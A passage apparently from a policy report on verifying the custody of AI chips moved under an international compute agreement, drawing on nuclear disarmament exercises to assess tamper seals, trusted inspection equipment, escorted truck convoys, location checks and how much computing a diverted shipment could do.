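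Published vulnerability assessments have found that skilled people can defeat many kinds of seal in ways that the usual examination does not reveal. These assessments include work by Johnston and Garcia at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2002.

Better training can raise p. The inspectorate could slip deliberately opened seals into the batches its staff examine, without telling them which ones. The sample has to be fairly large to be informative, because a reader who catches all 20 test seals could still have a true detection rate as low as 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The test also covers only the methods the testers know, so it shows little about a method that a state has developed in secret. Training therefore raises p more than it raises the 90 per cent ceiling.

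Inspectors can make it harder for the host to prepare by choosing the type of seal at random on the day, but they should use the same type for the whole shipment. If they mix three types among the 512 crates and the host can defeat one type, the host can pick three crates from the 170 or so sealed with it. If every crate has the same type, there is only a one-in-three chance that it will be the one the host can defeat. A patient host could still wait for a shipment sealed with that type, so random selection delays this kind of cheating more reliably than it prevents it.

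Putting two types of seal on every crate gives stronger protection. If the host has a 10 per cent chance of being able to defeat each type, and the two weaknesses are unrelated, it has only a 1 per cent chance of being able to defeat both. The maximum chance of detection therefore rises from 90 to 99 per cent. The second type adds 512 seals and 17 hours of reading.

The two types of seal need to differ in how they work and in how inspectors read them. Two passive seals with different etched patterns, photographed with the same reader, would share any flaw in the reader's software. A field-verifiable seal and a Cobra seal would have less in common, especially if different people examined them with separate equipment. Both would still depend on the same hasp and crate walls, which inspectors would have to check as carefully as the seals.

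## Making equipment that both sides can trust

Inspectors would read the 512 crate seals with one device, photograph the circuit boards with another and check the chips' signatures on a computer. If the host has handled this equipment, it could have altered the seal reader to accept a broken seal. If the inspectors bring their own, the host has to let foreign electronics into a data centre, where the devices could copy model weights, transmit recordings or damage a server.

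Warhead inspection has the same problem, and its specialists call the two assurances authentication and certification. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) defines authentication, which the inspectors need, as the procedures that verify that equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that compromises its results. Certification assures the host, through similar procedures, that the equipment does not reveal sensitive information.

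Authentication and certification are hard to combine. To authenticate a device, inspectors want to open it, test it and take samples to their own laboratory. But once the host has certified the device, it wants only people it trusts to have unsupervised access. If the device then measures something secret, the host may never let it leave the site.

### Information barriers

The secrecy problem is worst with the warhead itself. Inspectors want to know whether a closed container holds plutonium from a weapon, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier is a combination of equipment and procedures that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed.

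The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to verify plutonium and uranium removed from the two countries' weapons programmes, some of it still in classified shapes. Ordinary safeguards were unsuitable because they rely on inspectors seeing the measurements. Inspectors would instead check closed containers through an information barrier, then track them in storage with seals and surveillance. The technical work advanced a long way, but the initiative ended without an agreement to use the system.

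The United Kingdom and Norway started a similar project in 2007, the first time that a state with nuclear weapons and one without had worked together in this field. They designed a barrier jointly, and each country built a prototype. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a detector recorded the gamma radiation from a closed container, and software checked whether it matched the declared material. The device showed a green light for a match and a red light otherwise, then immediately deleted the data.

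A coloured light is little use to inspectors who doubt the electronics behind it, so the partners made the equipment easy to check by building it from standard commercial components in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then examine the one it had removed. After the measurement, they could still examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

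The prototypes first tested for cobalt-60, a substitute that posed no proliferation risk. A later version estimated whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above a threshold. The partners tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that this version worked in the laboratory but that the partners were still considering how to interpret its results for an unknown object in the field.

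### Rehearsing custody in Norway and Britain

The two countries also rehearsed inspections under a fictional treaty between "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and "Luvania", which did not. In the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009, Norwegians played the Torland hosts and British participants played the Luvanian inspectors. Torland had declared it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and the inspectors followed one of them.

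Before the dismantling began, the inspectors had the rooms swept for radiation. They then monitored everyone and everything that entered or left, except sealed containers that the hosts had declared. The hosts presented the bomb's core in a different sealed container at each agreed stage and put it in a secured store every night. The custody chain ended at a monitored storage site.

Torland supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, and its staff did all the measuring and sealing while the inspectors watched. It even issued numbered notepads and reviewed the notes. Norway and the United Kingdom report that both barrier prototypes worked but that the radiation sweeps took a lot of time. The exercise didn't include authenticating the host's equipment, so it tested the custody steps on the assumption that the instruments could be trusted.

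The partners exchanged roles in December 2010 and rehearsed a preliminary visit at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not explain how the containers were made, so the Norwegian inspectors could not identify possible diversion routes or judge whether a seal would protect a container. They also could not rule out that the hosts might spoof their radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules limited their time and their communication among themselves.

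Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should agree on procedures and define their terms well before an inspection, and that several preparatory visits would probably be necessary. The rules for access also had to cover equipment from delivery to removal. A cooperative host had made inspections easier, but only agreed procedures could protect either side if the other's attitude changed. In a chip agreement, attitudes could change halfway through the 120-day consolidation.

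### LETTERPRESS and transport

The exercise most like a chip shipment was LETTERPRESS, which Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden held in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons store in England. It covered the period from a warhead's removal from deployment to its delivery for dismantling, including storage and transport. Participants also practised checking the warheads that would remain in service and confirming that the host had declared everything at the site.

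The exercise followed two years of preparation. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) says the exercise was meant to give participants practical experience, develop procedures, and identify where new technology or changes to the host's procedures could help. The statement describes no failures or results because the partners were still writing their evaluation six months later. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website, reports that they later used the lessons to set up separate studies of verification strategies and technologies. LETTERPRESS is evidence that four governments considered custody in transport worth rehearsing, but much weaker evidence of how well the methods worked.

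Warhead transport was also the subject of a June 2022 tabletop exercise in Brussels with more than 50 participants from 19 countries. NTI (2022) says the participants examined possible procedures and technologies for transport and long-term storage, though a tabletop exercise doesn't require working equipment.

### The failed inspection at Jülich

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has tested its methods in two exercises called NuDiVe, which Germany and France organised at a research centre in Jülich. The first, in September 2019, simulated the dismantling of a warhead and focused on procedures. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports that Steinar Høibråten, who led the inspectors in that exercise, said working with the equipment had revealed unforeseen difficulties such as managing time. Evaluators criticised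 the time spent on adhesive seals and recommended more flexible procedures.

The organisers tried to provide that flexibility in April 2022. The fictional state of Ipindovia was reducing its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500, and inspectors had to verify that it dismantled one warhead and diverted none of the nuclear material. A radioactive source stood in for about 50 grams of plutonium.

The plan began with checks of the rooms, cameras and existing seals. The inspectors would then confirm the warhead's identity with a radiation template, which compares a new measurement with an earlier one without revealing either. After the host had dismantled the warhead behind closed doors, the inspectors would put an electronic seal on the container of nuclear material, take a new template and let the container leave.

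The plan failed at the electronic seal. *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes the sequence:

1. The hosts mistakenly thought the only available sealing computer had to stay in the equipment room. They proposed moving the unsealed container there, and the inspectors present agreed without consulting their leader.
2. Nobody had searched that room for radioactive material or hidden exits, because the container was never supposed to enter it.
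3. The computer that operated the seal failed. Technicians brought in a replacement that neither side had authenticated.
4. A camera failed while the container was in the room.

The accounts of the camera failure differ. The organisers say one of the room's two cameras still covered the work. In *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the inspectors say the only camera with a view of the container went blank for more than 20 minutes. Earlier footage showed a host leaning over the unsealed container while the lone inspector was busy with the seal. As many as six hosts had surrounded that inspector.

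The hosts remained confident that no material could have gone missing. The inspectors found the evidence insufficient and refused to confirm the dismantling. They had no proof of diversion but could not rule it out, and by the time they understood the problem, the container had left the building.

The replacement computer created a separate problem. The evaluators, Leesa Duckworth and three colleagues, pointed out that the failed computer could have put malicious code into the seal. A second computer that also lacked authentication could not rule this out, because it might confirm a false result.

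The host was also careless about its own protection. The inspectors asked it to copy data onto a storage device they had brought, and the host connected the device to an authenticated terminal without knowing what was on it. The organisers called this a serious breach. In a data centre, connecting an unknown device could let in software that steals model weights.

The evaluators also found a gap in the custody of the template device. They considered this worse than losing one item, because a compromised device could make every later dismantling look genuine. So many of the device's screws had also come loose in transport that specialists from Sandia had to reassemble it.

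Covid restrictions had prevented much of the usual preparation, and four of the six inspectors reported little verification experience or technical knowledge. The evaluators recommended better training, assigning at least two inspectors to every task, and requiring team leaders to approve any departure from procedure. The organisers concluded that preparation should concentrate on steps that inspectors cannot repeat, particularly moving and sealing containers. For the invented shipment, preparation would concentrate on the minutes between unplugging a server and sealing its crate.

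### Choosing devices by lot

Even when both sides design a device together, they still need to check that each unit matches the design. Tests alone cannot show this, because a device could contain what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that makes it work correctly during tests and give altered results in use. For example, a seal reader might accept any seal after scanning a certain bar code.

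Tolk recommends starting with simple equipment, complete documentation and source code that the parties can inspect. Buyers should obtain parts anonymously where possible, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. He also suggests buying enough of the critical components for the whole agreement, ideally from a single production lot, which makes samples easier to compare. But if someone has altered that lot at the factory, every device will have the same flaw.

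The inspectors can then choose some devices at random to use and take others apart. For example, if the host supplies 12 seal readers for six inspectors at the receiving dock, the inspectors can draw lots to choose which six to use and dismantle the rest.

| Readers the host altered | Chance that all of them escape dismantling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.1% |

A host that alters only one reader therefore has an even chance of getting it into use. But that reader would examine only about a sixth of the crates. If the inspectors also assign the crates at random, the chance that three opened crates would all go to the altered reader is about 1 in 200.

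These odds assume that the laboratory detects every alteration in the readers it examines. If it detects only half of them, a single altered reader goes undetected 75 per cent of the time. X-rays, microscopes and comparison with a trusted reference copy help, but a state could hide a change inside a microchip where an examiner would struggle to find it.

If the inspectors supply the readers, the host can also select some at random and take them apart to look for transmitters or hidden memory. It can test working devices for radio signals, sound and stray signals on cables. Even the time a measurement takes can reveal a secret. Tolk gives the example of a short radiation measurement, which would suggest a strong source. Likewise, if a device took longer to check a fuller drive, its running time would show roughly how much data the drive held. Designers could prevent this by making every check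 take the same amount of time.

### Storage under two seals

Once both sides have accepted a device, neither should be alone with it. They can lock it in a box with one seal from each side, so each can tell whether the other has opened it. The box should stay in view of a camera, and the two sides should open it together.

The *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes a similar procedure. Each instrument had a numbered authentication seal and stayed in a sealed box when not in use. A host opened the box at an inspector's request, then kept the instrument in the inspectors' sight. If the inspectors lost sight of it, one of them checked its identification number or the teams began a dispute procedure.

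The camera that photographed the seals had to go into the box too, so the organisers supplied two cameras and had each photograph the other's seal. Before locking up the sealing equipment, the teams photographed the new seal for the box, then watched it until a host applied it.

In practice, the teams did not always reseal the box after opening it. One host entered the empty equipment room, opened a box and searched through it without being asked to by an inspector. Chip inspectors would need to assign someone to watch the equipment, because everyone else would be watching the servers.

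### Using these methods for chips

A commercial AI chip is easier to inspect than a warhead because its appearance is not secret. Inspectors can photograph an H100 and publish its dimensions without revealing anything a buyer couldn't see. So they need no information barrier to check its identity, and when a check fails, they can see why instead of learning only that it failed.

This also makes random selection more effective. Tolk warns that inspectors cannot take a device away for testing once it has measured a sensitive item. But a seal reader that has photographed only seals and crate walls contains nothing that sensitive, so the inspectors could dismantle it after the shipment arrives. A host that altered a reader would therefore still risk discovery after the inspectors had chosen it for use.

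Digital signatures further reduce the need for trusted equipment. Unlike a photograph of a seal, a signed attestation reply has built-in protection against tampering, so the host's own computer can carry the messages and inspectors can check the reply on their own computer outside the data centre. No inspection device has to touch the server, but inspectors must still guard against a reply relayed from another chip.

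The Jülich teams used hashes to protect photographs. A host generated a hash of the image on an authenticated terminal while inspectors watched, then the teams passed the value to the inspectors' office by voice. The hash could reveal only later changes to the file, so the camera and the terminal still had to be trustworthy.

Stored data are a better reason for an information barrier. The simplest solution is for the host to remove the drives before the inspection and record them separately. If the drives have to travel in the servers, or if the host uses its own secret firmware, a barrier could check the drives or firmware against a hash recorded at registration and show only whether they match. Both sides would have to guard the barrier device and the reference hash, as the trouble with the template device at Jülich shows.

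The layout of a data centre may also be sensitive, especially if the military uses it. The host could cover other racks and mark areas that inspectors may not enter, as in Norway. But inspectors who cannot see the exits cannot rule out a diversion route, as happened in the 2010 exercise. Packing the crates in a separate, empty room near the loading dock would help, because the host could let inspectors search that room thoroughly without showing them the rest of the building. The inspectors would still have to escort each server from its rack.

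Baker considers such secrecy concerns manageable because nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. His view depends on developers first producing methods of chip inspection that protect privacy and security. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They still think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. Their proposals include special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Moving a switched-off chip is a narrower task, but the seal readers, cameras and computers used for it would need the same kind of joint checking.

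Searching for hidden chips is harder than searching for hidden plutonium. At Jülich, people and containers passed between detectors that could pick up 50 grams of lightly shielded plutonium. Chips emit no radiation that would reveal them, and a worker could carry a module out in a bag. Inspectors would have to rely on bag searches, X-ray scanners and metal detectors at the exits. Security teams also use devices that send out radio waves and detect the response from semiconductors, even unpowered ones. These devices work only at short range and cannot distinguish an AI chip from a telephone, so they would be useful in an empty packing room but not in a data hall.

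The number of chips is another difficulty. The Jülich teams spent three days on one simulated warhead and still failed to verify it. An agreement covering millions of chips would need procedures that ordinary staff could repeat hundreds of times a day. It would also need spare devices that both sides had already accepted, because if the only approved seal reader broke at the dock, the inspectors would have to wait or use one they had no reason to trust.

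## Moving chips under escort

Goods are easier to steal or swap on the road than in a guarded building. More than half of the thefts recorded in the IAEA's incident database since 1995 happened during transport, according to an agency official quoted in Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*. States report the incidents in the database, so the figure is unlikely to include cases in which a state diverted its own goods.

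In the hypothetical shipment, a gang could hijack one of the 32 trucks, or the host could arrange for a few crates to go missing from a truck on the way. Guards protect against the gang, but they work for the host, so the inspectors need their own evidence of what happened on the road.

### Guarding against thieves

The IAEA's guidance on protecting nuclear material in transport, Nuclear Security Series No. 26-G, makes the state responsible for protection and sets stricter measures for more dangerous material. For the top category, at least one vehicle with guards should accompany each loaded truck, and a control centre should track the shipment and stay in constant voice contact. The crew should be able to disable the truck within seconds, so that hijackers can't drive it away before help arrives.

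The US Office of Secure Transportation, part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), moves nuclear weapons and material by road in much the same way. According to NNSA, the cargo travels in heavily modified tractor-trailers, armed federal agents follow in other vehicles, and a control centre in Albuquerque monitors every convoy around the clock. The office has covered more than 140 million miles since 1975 without an accident that killed anyone or released radioactive material. This impressive safety record isn't evidence that the office would detect cheating by its own staff. *Suspended agent had 'unauthorized access' to nukes* (Bogardus, 2017) reports that a suspended agent got into a weapons storage area in July 2011, and that the office took six days to open an investigation.

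Commercial carriers have a less demanding standard, *Trucking Security Requirements* (2023), from the Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA). TAPA brings together manufacturers, carriers and police to reduce cargo theft. The standard has three security levels, with escorts and monitored alarms as optional extras. At the lowest level, a carrier's own trained employee can do the certification audit.

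TAPA's standard relies heavily on the carrier's honesty, as its sampling rule shows. For a fleet of 32 trucks, the auditor has to inspect three, which the carrier chooses from nine that the auditor names. If half the fleet were defective, the carrier would have to show the auditor a defective truck only about 6 per cent of the time, whereas three trucks picked at random would include at least one defective truck about 89 per cent of the time. The rule saves honest carriers money, but an inspectorate couldn't use it. TAPA's 2026 edition moves sampling into a separate document, according to IUMI's *TAPA EMEA updates supply chain security standards*, so the details may have changed.

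Governments don't always check carriers closely either. Exchange Monitor reports that the US Government Accountability Office found that no federal or state agency directly inspected the carriers of radioactive sources for compliance with the nuclear regulator's security rules.

### Adding escorts for the inspectors

A chip convoy would therefore need both the host's guards and unarmed inspectors as escorts. The guards would protect the cargo, while the inspectors would keep the trucks in sight and report what they saw. If police ordered the inspectors away from a truck, they couldn't refuse, but the other parties to the agreement would know within minutes.

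Some of the IAEA's precautions against thieves need changing when the host is also a suspect. The agency recommends varying routes and telling as few people as possible. But if the host alone chooses the route, it can prepare a workshop beside the road. The two sides could instead agree on three routes in advance and draw one by lot on the morning of departure, so that neither the host nor thieves could predict the route.

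The IAEA also accepts an intact seal on a freight container's door instead of checking every package inside. For chips, the inspectors should read the crate seals as well, because a host that can defeat the door seal can reach all 16 crates.

For the top category of material, the agency suggests at least two people in each vehicle, so that each can notice if the other does something unauthorised. An inspector in the cab could watch the driver but not the rear doors, so it is better for the inspector to ride in a car behind the truck.

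### From notice to handover

A convoy of eight trucks could follow this procedure.

1. **Notice.** The host gives the 14 days' notice that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires. It also submits a plan that names the trucks, crews, possible routes, stops and the people who may accept delivery. The monitored facility confirms that it is ready.
2. **Search.** Inspectors search each empty trailer for false walls, hidden cargo and equipment that could power a server. They keep the trailer in sight until loading starts.
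3. **Loading and sealing.** The host's crew loads the crates while one person from each side compares the crate and seal numbers with the custody record. This takes about half an hour per truck. The host and the carrier sign the handover, and an inspector puts an electronic seal on the doors.
4. **Departure.** The two sides draw the route, and the control room receives the timetable.
5. **Position reports.** Trackers report every minute to a control room staffed by both sides. The escorts also call in every hour and at every stop.
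6. **Rest stop.** The trucks park at a guarded site that both sides have searched. Inspectors watch the doors throughout and read the truck seals before leaving.
7. **Handover.** At the facility, an inspector and the operator read the truck seal, open the doors and read the 16 crate seals. The carrier and the operator then sign for 16 crates. If a seal looks suspicious, they note it on the receipt and set the crate aside.

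The escorts should not also keep the custody record. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* similarly recommends that no single person inside a nuclear facility both handle material and update its records. For a convoy, staff in the control room could make the entries from the escorts' reports.

The 48 hours could consist of two 20-hour drives with eight hours' rest between them. This would be well within the limit for the US agents, who can travel continuously for up to 32 hours before eight hours of stationary rest, according to NNSA's archived page *Secure Transportation*. At an average of 65 kilometres per hour, including short stops, the convoy would cover about 2,600 kilometres.

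The timetable should set a time for each of perhaps ten points along the route, because a truck with only a limit on its total journey time could drive fast, stop for two hours and still arrive on time. If a truck is more than 30 minutes late at any point, the control room calls the escorts and asks why. A tighter limit would produce too many alarms from ordinary traffic.

### Breakdowns and accidents

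A host that wants time alone with a truck could fake a breakdown, so the two sides need to agree in advance on how to handle breakdowns. Tractor-trailers help because the engine is in a tractor unit that detaches from the trailer. If each convoy brings a spare tractor, the crew can replace a broken one without opening the sealed trailer.

If the trailer itself is damaged, the crew has to move the crates to another one. Inspectors search the replacement trailer, then read all 16 crate seals before and after the move. Reading the seals takes about an hour, and someone has to watch both trailers throughout.

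After a crash or a fire, rescue comes first, even if firefighters have to cut the seals. Once it is safe, the inspectors photograph what they can, count the crates and read the remaining seals. Chips from any opened crate count as unconfirmed.

The IAEA recommends choosing safe havens along the route before departure, and NNSA's convoys shelter at previously identified sites in bad weather. Safe havens would also help against a staged breakdown. If one truck stops, some inspectors can stay with it while the rest continue with the convoy. If a second truck stops elsewhere, the escort is spread too thin, so the remaining trucks should drive to the nearest safe haven and wait.

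### Tracking the trucks and crates

Escorts lose sight of trucks in traffic, darkness and fog. Tracking equipment can cover some of these gaps.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite tracker on the truck | The truck's route and stops | The crates may no longer be on the truck |
| Tracker on each crate | Whether a crate has left the truck | Someone can detach it and leave it behind |
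| Camera in the cargo space | Whether anyone has opened or moved a crate | It can't see behind other crates, and someone could feed it false video |
| Hidden tracker | A diversion by someone who hasn't found it | A careful search can find it |
| Signal delay | The rough location of a running chip | It doesn't work while the chip is off |

A satellite tracker calculates its position from satellite signals and sends it to the control room. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, GPS is accurate to about three metres in good conditions, but someone can fake the signals with about $200 worth of equipment. The tracker would then report that the truck was on the motorway while the truck was in a warehouse. Mobile networks can provide a second position, accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in most urban areas, but a host state may control the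 network. The best check is to compare the truck's tracker with a separate one in the inspectors' car, as long as the inspectors can still see the truck.

Trackers also lose their signal in tunnels and remote areas. An older edition of TAPA's *Trucking Security Requirements* (2014) calls these areas "black spots" and also applies the term to places where reports arrive more than an hour late. Inspectors should drive all three routes beforehand and map the black spots, so that the host can't later invent one to explain missing reports.

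The carrier's own recorders are weak evidence because the carrier can tamper with them. FreightWaves' *CVSA Approves 17 Changes to 2026 Out-of-Service Criteria* describes a new rule for North American trucks, under which roadside inspectors can take a driver off the road if the driver or carrier has tampered with the electronic driving log so badly that the inspectors can't tell what happened. Chip inspectors would need trackers that both sides had examined and stored under joint seals.

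Crate trackers may not receive satellite signals inside a metal trailer. They could instead use short-range radio to contact a unit on the truck, which would raise an alarm if any of the 16 trackers stopped responding. Each tracker should sit under the crate's seal, so nobody can remove it and leave it in the trailer without disturbing the seal.

Cameras taking one picture per minute from each truck would produce about 92,000 pictures for the shipment. Software could flag changes, so that inspectors only have to look at those and at pictures from the stops. Each camera should sign each picture and its time with a private key, so that nobody can replay an earlier recording. A signature doesn't help if someone places a screen in front of the lens, so inspectors should also check the camera's position and surroundings at each stop.

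US authorities have reportedly used hidden trackers on AI servers. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that officials placed trackers in selected shipments they considered likely to reach China illegally (article published by Maritime Professional as *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Reuters couldn't determine how often officials had tracked chips this way.

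Smugglers already know about hidden trackers. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and another source had seen videos of resellers removing them. A host with a state's resources would presumably search more thoroughly. Hidden devices would also cause trouble under an agreement, because the host could reasonably ask what else the inspectors had put in its servers. In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. Declared trackers are a better choice, even though the host knows where they are.

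### Location checks by signal delay

A running chip can provide evidence of its location. IAPS describes a method that uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places.

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as the inspectors did at registration, and times the reply.
2. The delay sets a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres.
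3. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

The host can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but it can't send one faster than physics allows. It may still make the chip seem closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. IAPS warns that dark fibre, meaning cable outside the busy public network, can carry signals with less delay than the system expects. A landmark that calculates with the highest possible signal speed avoids this error, but the circle in which the chip could be is larger. The method also assumes that the private key has stayed inside the chip.

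IAPS estimates that a chip can be located to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and conditions. This is often enough to tell whether the chip is in the wrong country, which is what matters most for export controls. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The method is of little use for chips in transit. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also from IAPS, notes that it offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are deployed. A crated server has no power or network connection, so its chips can't reply. Starting the servers at the rest stop would require up to 10 kilowatts each and would give the host a chance to use them. Even at its best precision, the check couldn't distinguish a chip in the truck from one in a nearby building.

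The check is more useful at each end of the journey, when the chips could reply from the old data centre shortly before packing and from the monitored facility after installation. In normal operation, IAPS would treat a chip that stopped reporting as suspicious. During an approved move, chips are expected to stop reporting, so the host could use the move to hide a diversion. The inspectorate should therefore suspend the alarm only for the listed chips and only until their planned installation date. If the chips are going into storage, they could stop reporting for months, and the inspectors would have to rely on seals and cameras instead.

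### Transfer hubs and the Malaysian seizures

Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026 illustrate the risk when goods change carriers. On 5 June, customs officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth about $13 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The shipping papers described the servers as computer components. On 15 October, officers intercepted another 30 servers, which had been declared as electric components and which Associated Press (2026) values at about $12.2 million.

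The October shipment came from one Asian country and was bound for another without the permit Malaysia has required since 2025 for US-origin AI chips. Customs officials believe the same syndicate was behind both shipments and at least three other cases. They haven't named the countries involved. Tom's Hardware considers China the most likely destination, but the type of chip and the intended recipient are unknown.

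Together, the two seizures involved 102 servers, about a fifth as many as in the invented shipment. Both took place in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can wait for another flight without formally entering the country. At a hub like this, a smuggler can change the carrier, the papers and the description of the goods. The next carrier sees only a closed box and a plausible document. Customs officers can open the box, as they did here, but nobody knows how many similar shipments they missed.

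The IAEA advises keeping the number and duration of transfers to a minimum, and the same advice suits chips. A direct journey by road is preferable to a shorter one through an airport. If the chips have to fly, the inspectors should watch the crates from the truck to the aircraft and read the seals before and after the transfer. Each reading of all 512 seals would take six inspectors almost three hours. The inspectorate could also send the hub's customs office the crate numbers and a true description of the goods in advance, so that officers would notice if the same crates turned up under a different description.

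### Planning the 32 truckloads

The shipment could travel in four convoys of eight trucks, leaving on successive days. Each convoy would carry 1,024 chips worth about $32 million. Larger convoys would need fewer escorts per truck, but an attack or a blocked road would affect more chips at once.

The number of inspectors is harder to settle. The costs below rest on invented but plausible assumptions:

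- Each escort car carries three people, so that one can drive and one can watch while the third rests.
- Each person works five days, with one for loading, two on the road, one for unloading and one for the journey home.
- Each escort-day costs $1,000, including the car.
- The host provides one guard car per truck, as the IAEA recommends for its top category of material. This adds up to 480 guard-days, or $480,000.
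- Trucks, drivers, trackers, seals and the staff at both ends cost the same under every plan, so the comparison leaves them out.

To estimate the chance of detection, suppose the host opens three crates on one truck. As in the earlier seal calculation, inspectors notice each opened seal half the time, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the host can defeat every seal. Suppose also that escorts in a car following a single truck notice the theft 95 per cent of the time, and that escorts in two cars watching eight trucks notice it 80 per cent of the time, in both cases independently of the seals.

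| Plan | Inspectors on the road | Inspector-days | Cost of all escorts | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals only | 0 | 0 | $480,000 | 79% |
| Seals, with escorts for a random 8 of the 32 trucks | 24 | 120 | $600,000 | 79–84% |
| Seals, with two inspector cars per convoy | 24 | 120 | $600,000 | 96% |
| Seals, with one inspector car per truck | 96 | 480 | $960,000 | 99% |

Random escort performs poorly because the host can see the inspectors' cars. It can wait until the convoy leaves, then take crates from an unescorted truck. The chance of detection rises to 84 per cent only if the host must choose its truck before the draw, for example because it needs time to build a false wall into the trailer. Unannounced roadside checks would make random inspection more effective, since the host couldn't know which truck the inspectors would stop next.

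Escorting each convoy with two cars takes the same number of inspectors as random escort, but covers every truck. The weakness is that traffic can easily hide a truck from the inspectors, since eight trucks, each 16 metres long and 50 metres apart, stretch over almost half a kilometre. The convoy would have to slow down and regroup whenever the inspectors lost sight of a truck. Random escort makes more sense for small owners who each send a single truck, because they have no convoy to join.

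Full escort is affordable for this shipment because it costs $960,000, about 0.75 per cent of the value of the chips. A permanent specialist service would cost far more. For comparison, the Department of Energy budget includes $448.8 million for secure nuclear transport in fiscal year 2026, and the department has requested $587.1 million for 2027.

Finding enough inspectors would be harder than paying for them. Moving a million chips in the same way would take about 7,800 truckloads. With one inspector car per truck, this would require about 117,000 inspector-days within the 120-day consolidation, eight times the number IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2021. Two cars per convoy would reduce the total to about 29,000 inspector-days, still twice the IAEA's figure.

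## Showing that chips were not used on the way

If the host gets past the seals and escorts, runs the chips and returns them intact, little evidence remains. Running an AI chip doesn't use up anything an inspector could weigh or count, and its high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off. On arrival, every chip would still sign the inspector's challenge with the same key and report the same firmware, because attestation describes only a chip's present state.

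### How much computing a journey could hide

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. In 48 hours (172,800 seconds), the hypothetical shipment of 4,096 chips could therefore perform 4,096 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 172,800 operations, or about 2.8 × 10^23.

That is below the 10^24 operations at which the draft agreement bans new training runs, but almost three times the limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models. One truckload of 128 chips would perform about 8.8 × 10^21 operations, just under the 10^22 at which a run needs approval. At the faster 8-bit rate used earlier, a truckload would perform 2.2 × 10^22, which is above that threshold.

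For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The whole shipment could do about 7 per cent of that in 48 hours. Scher and colleagues also point out that better algorithms and data allow the same amount of computing to produce more capable models each year, so the same 48 hours would become more valuable over time.

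Driving and handling would take up much of the 48 hours. The planned journey has 40 hours of driving and an eight-hour rest. If a prepared crew needs two hours to unload a truck and unpack, connect and start the servers, and another two hours to reverse these steps, the rest stop leaves four hours for computing. A host that had evaded the escorts could fly the chips over most of the route and perhaps gain 24 hours.

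| Chips running | All 48 hours | 24 hours | Four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crate (8) | 5.5 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| One truck (128) | 8.8 × 10^21 | 4.4 × 10^21 | 7.4 × 10^20 |
| One convoy (1,024) | 7.1 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 5.9 × 10^21 |
| Whole shipment (4,096) | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The host can save a partly trained model on one truck and continue training it on the next, so the table's figure for a single truck at a rest stop understates the risk. Fourteen trucks running their chips for four hours each would together exceed 10^22 operations. Inspectors therefore need a running total across journeys.

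Scher and Thiergart describe a method for data centres that they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The same calculation works for transport. At the speed assumed above, 10^22 operations take about 6,900 chip-hours, and the shipment spends about 197,000 chip-hours on the road. Inspectors would have to rule out use during more than 96 per cent of those hours to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for an unapproved run of that size.

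### Denying the chips power

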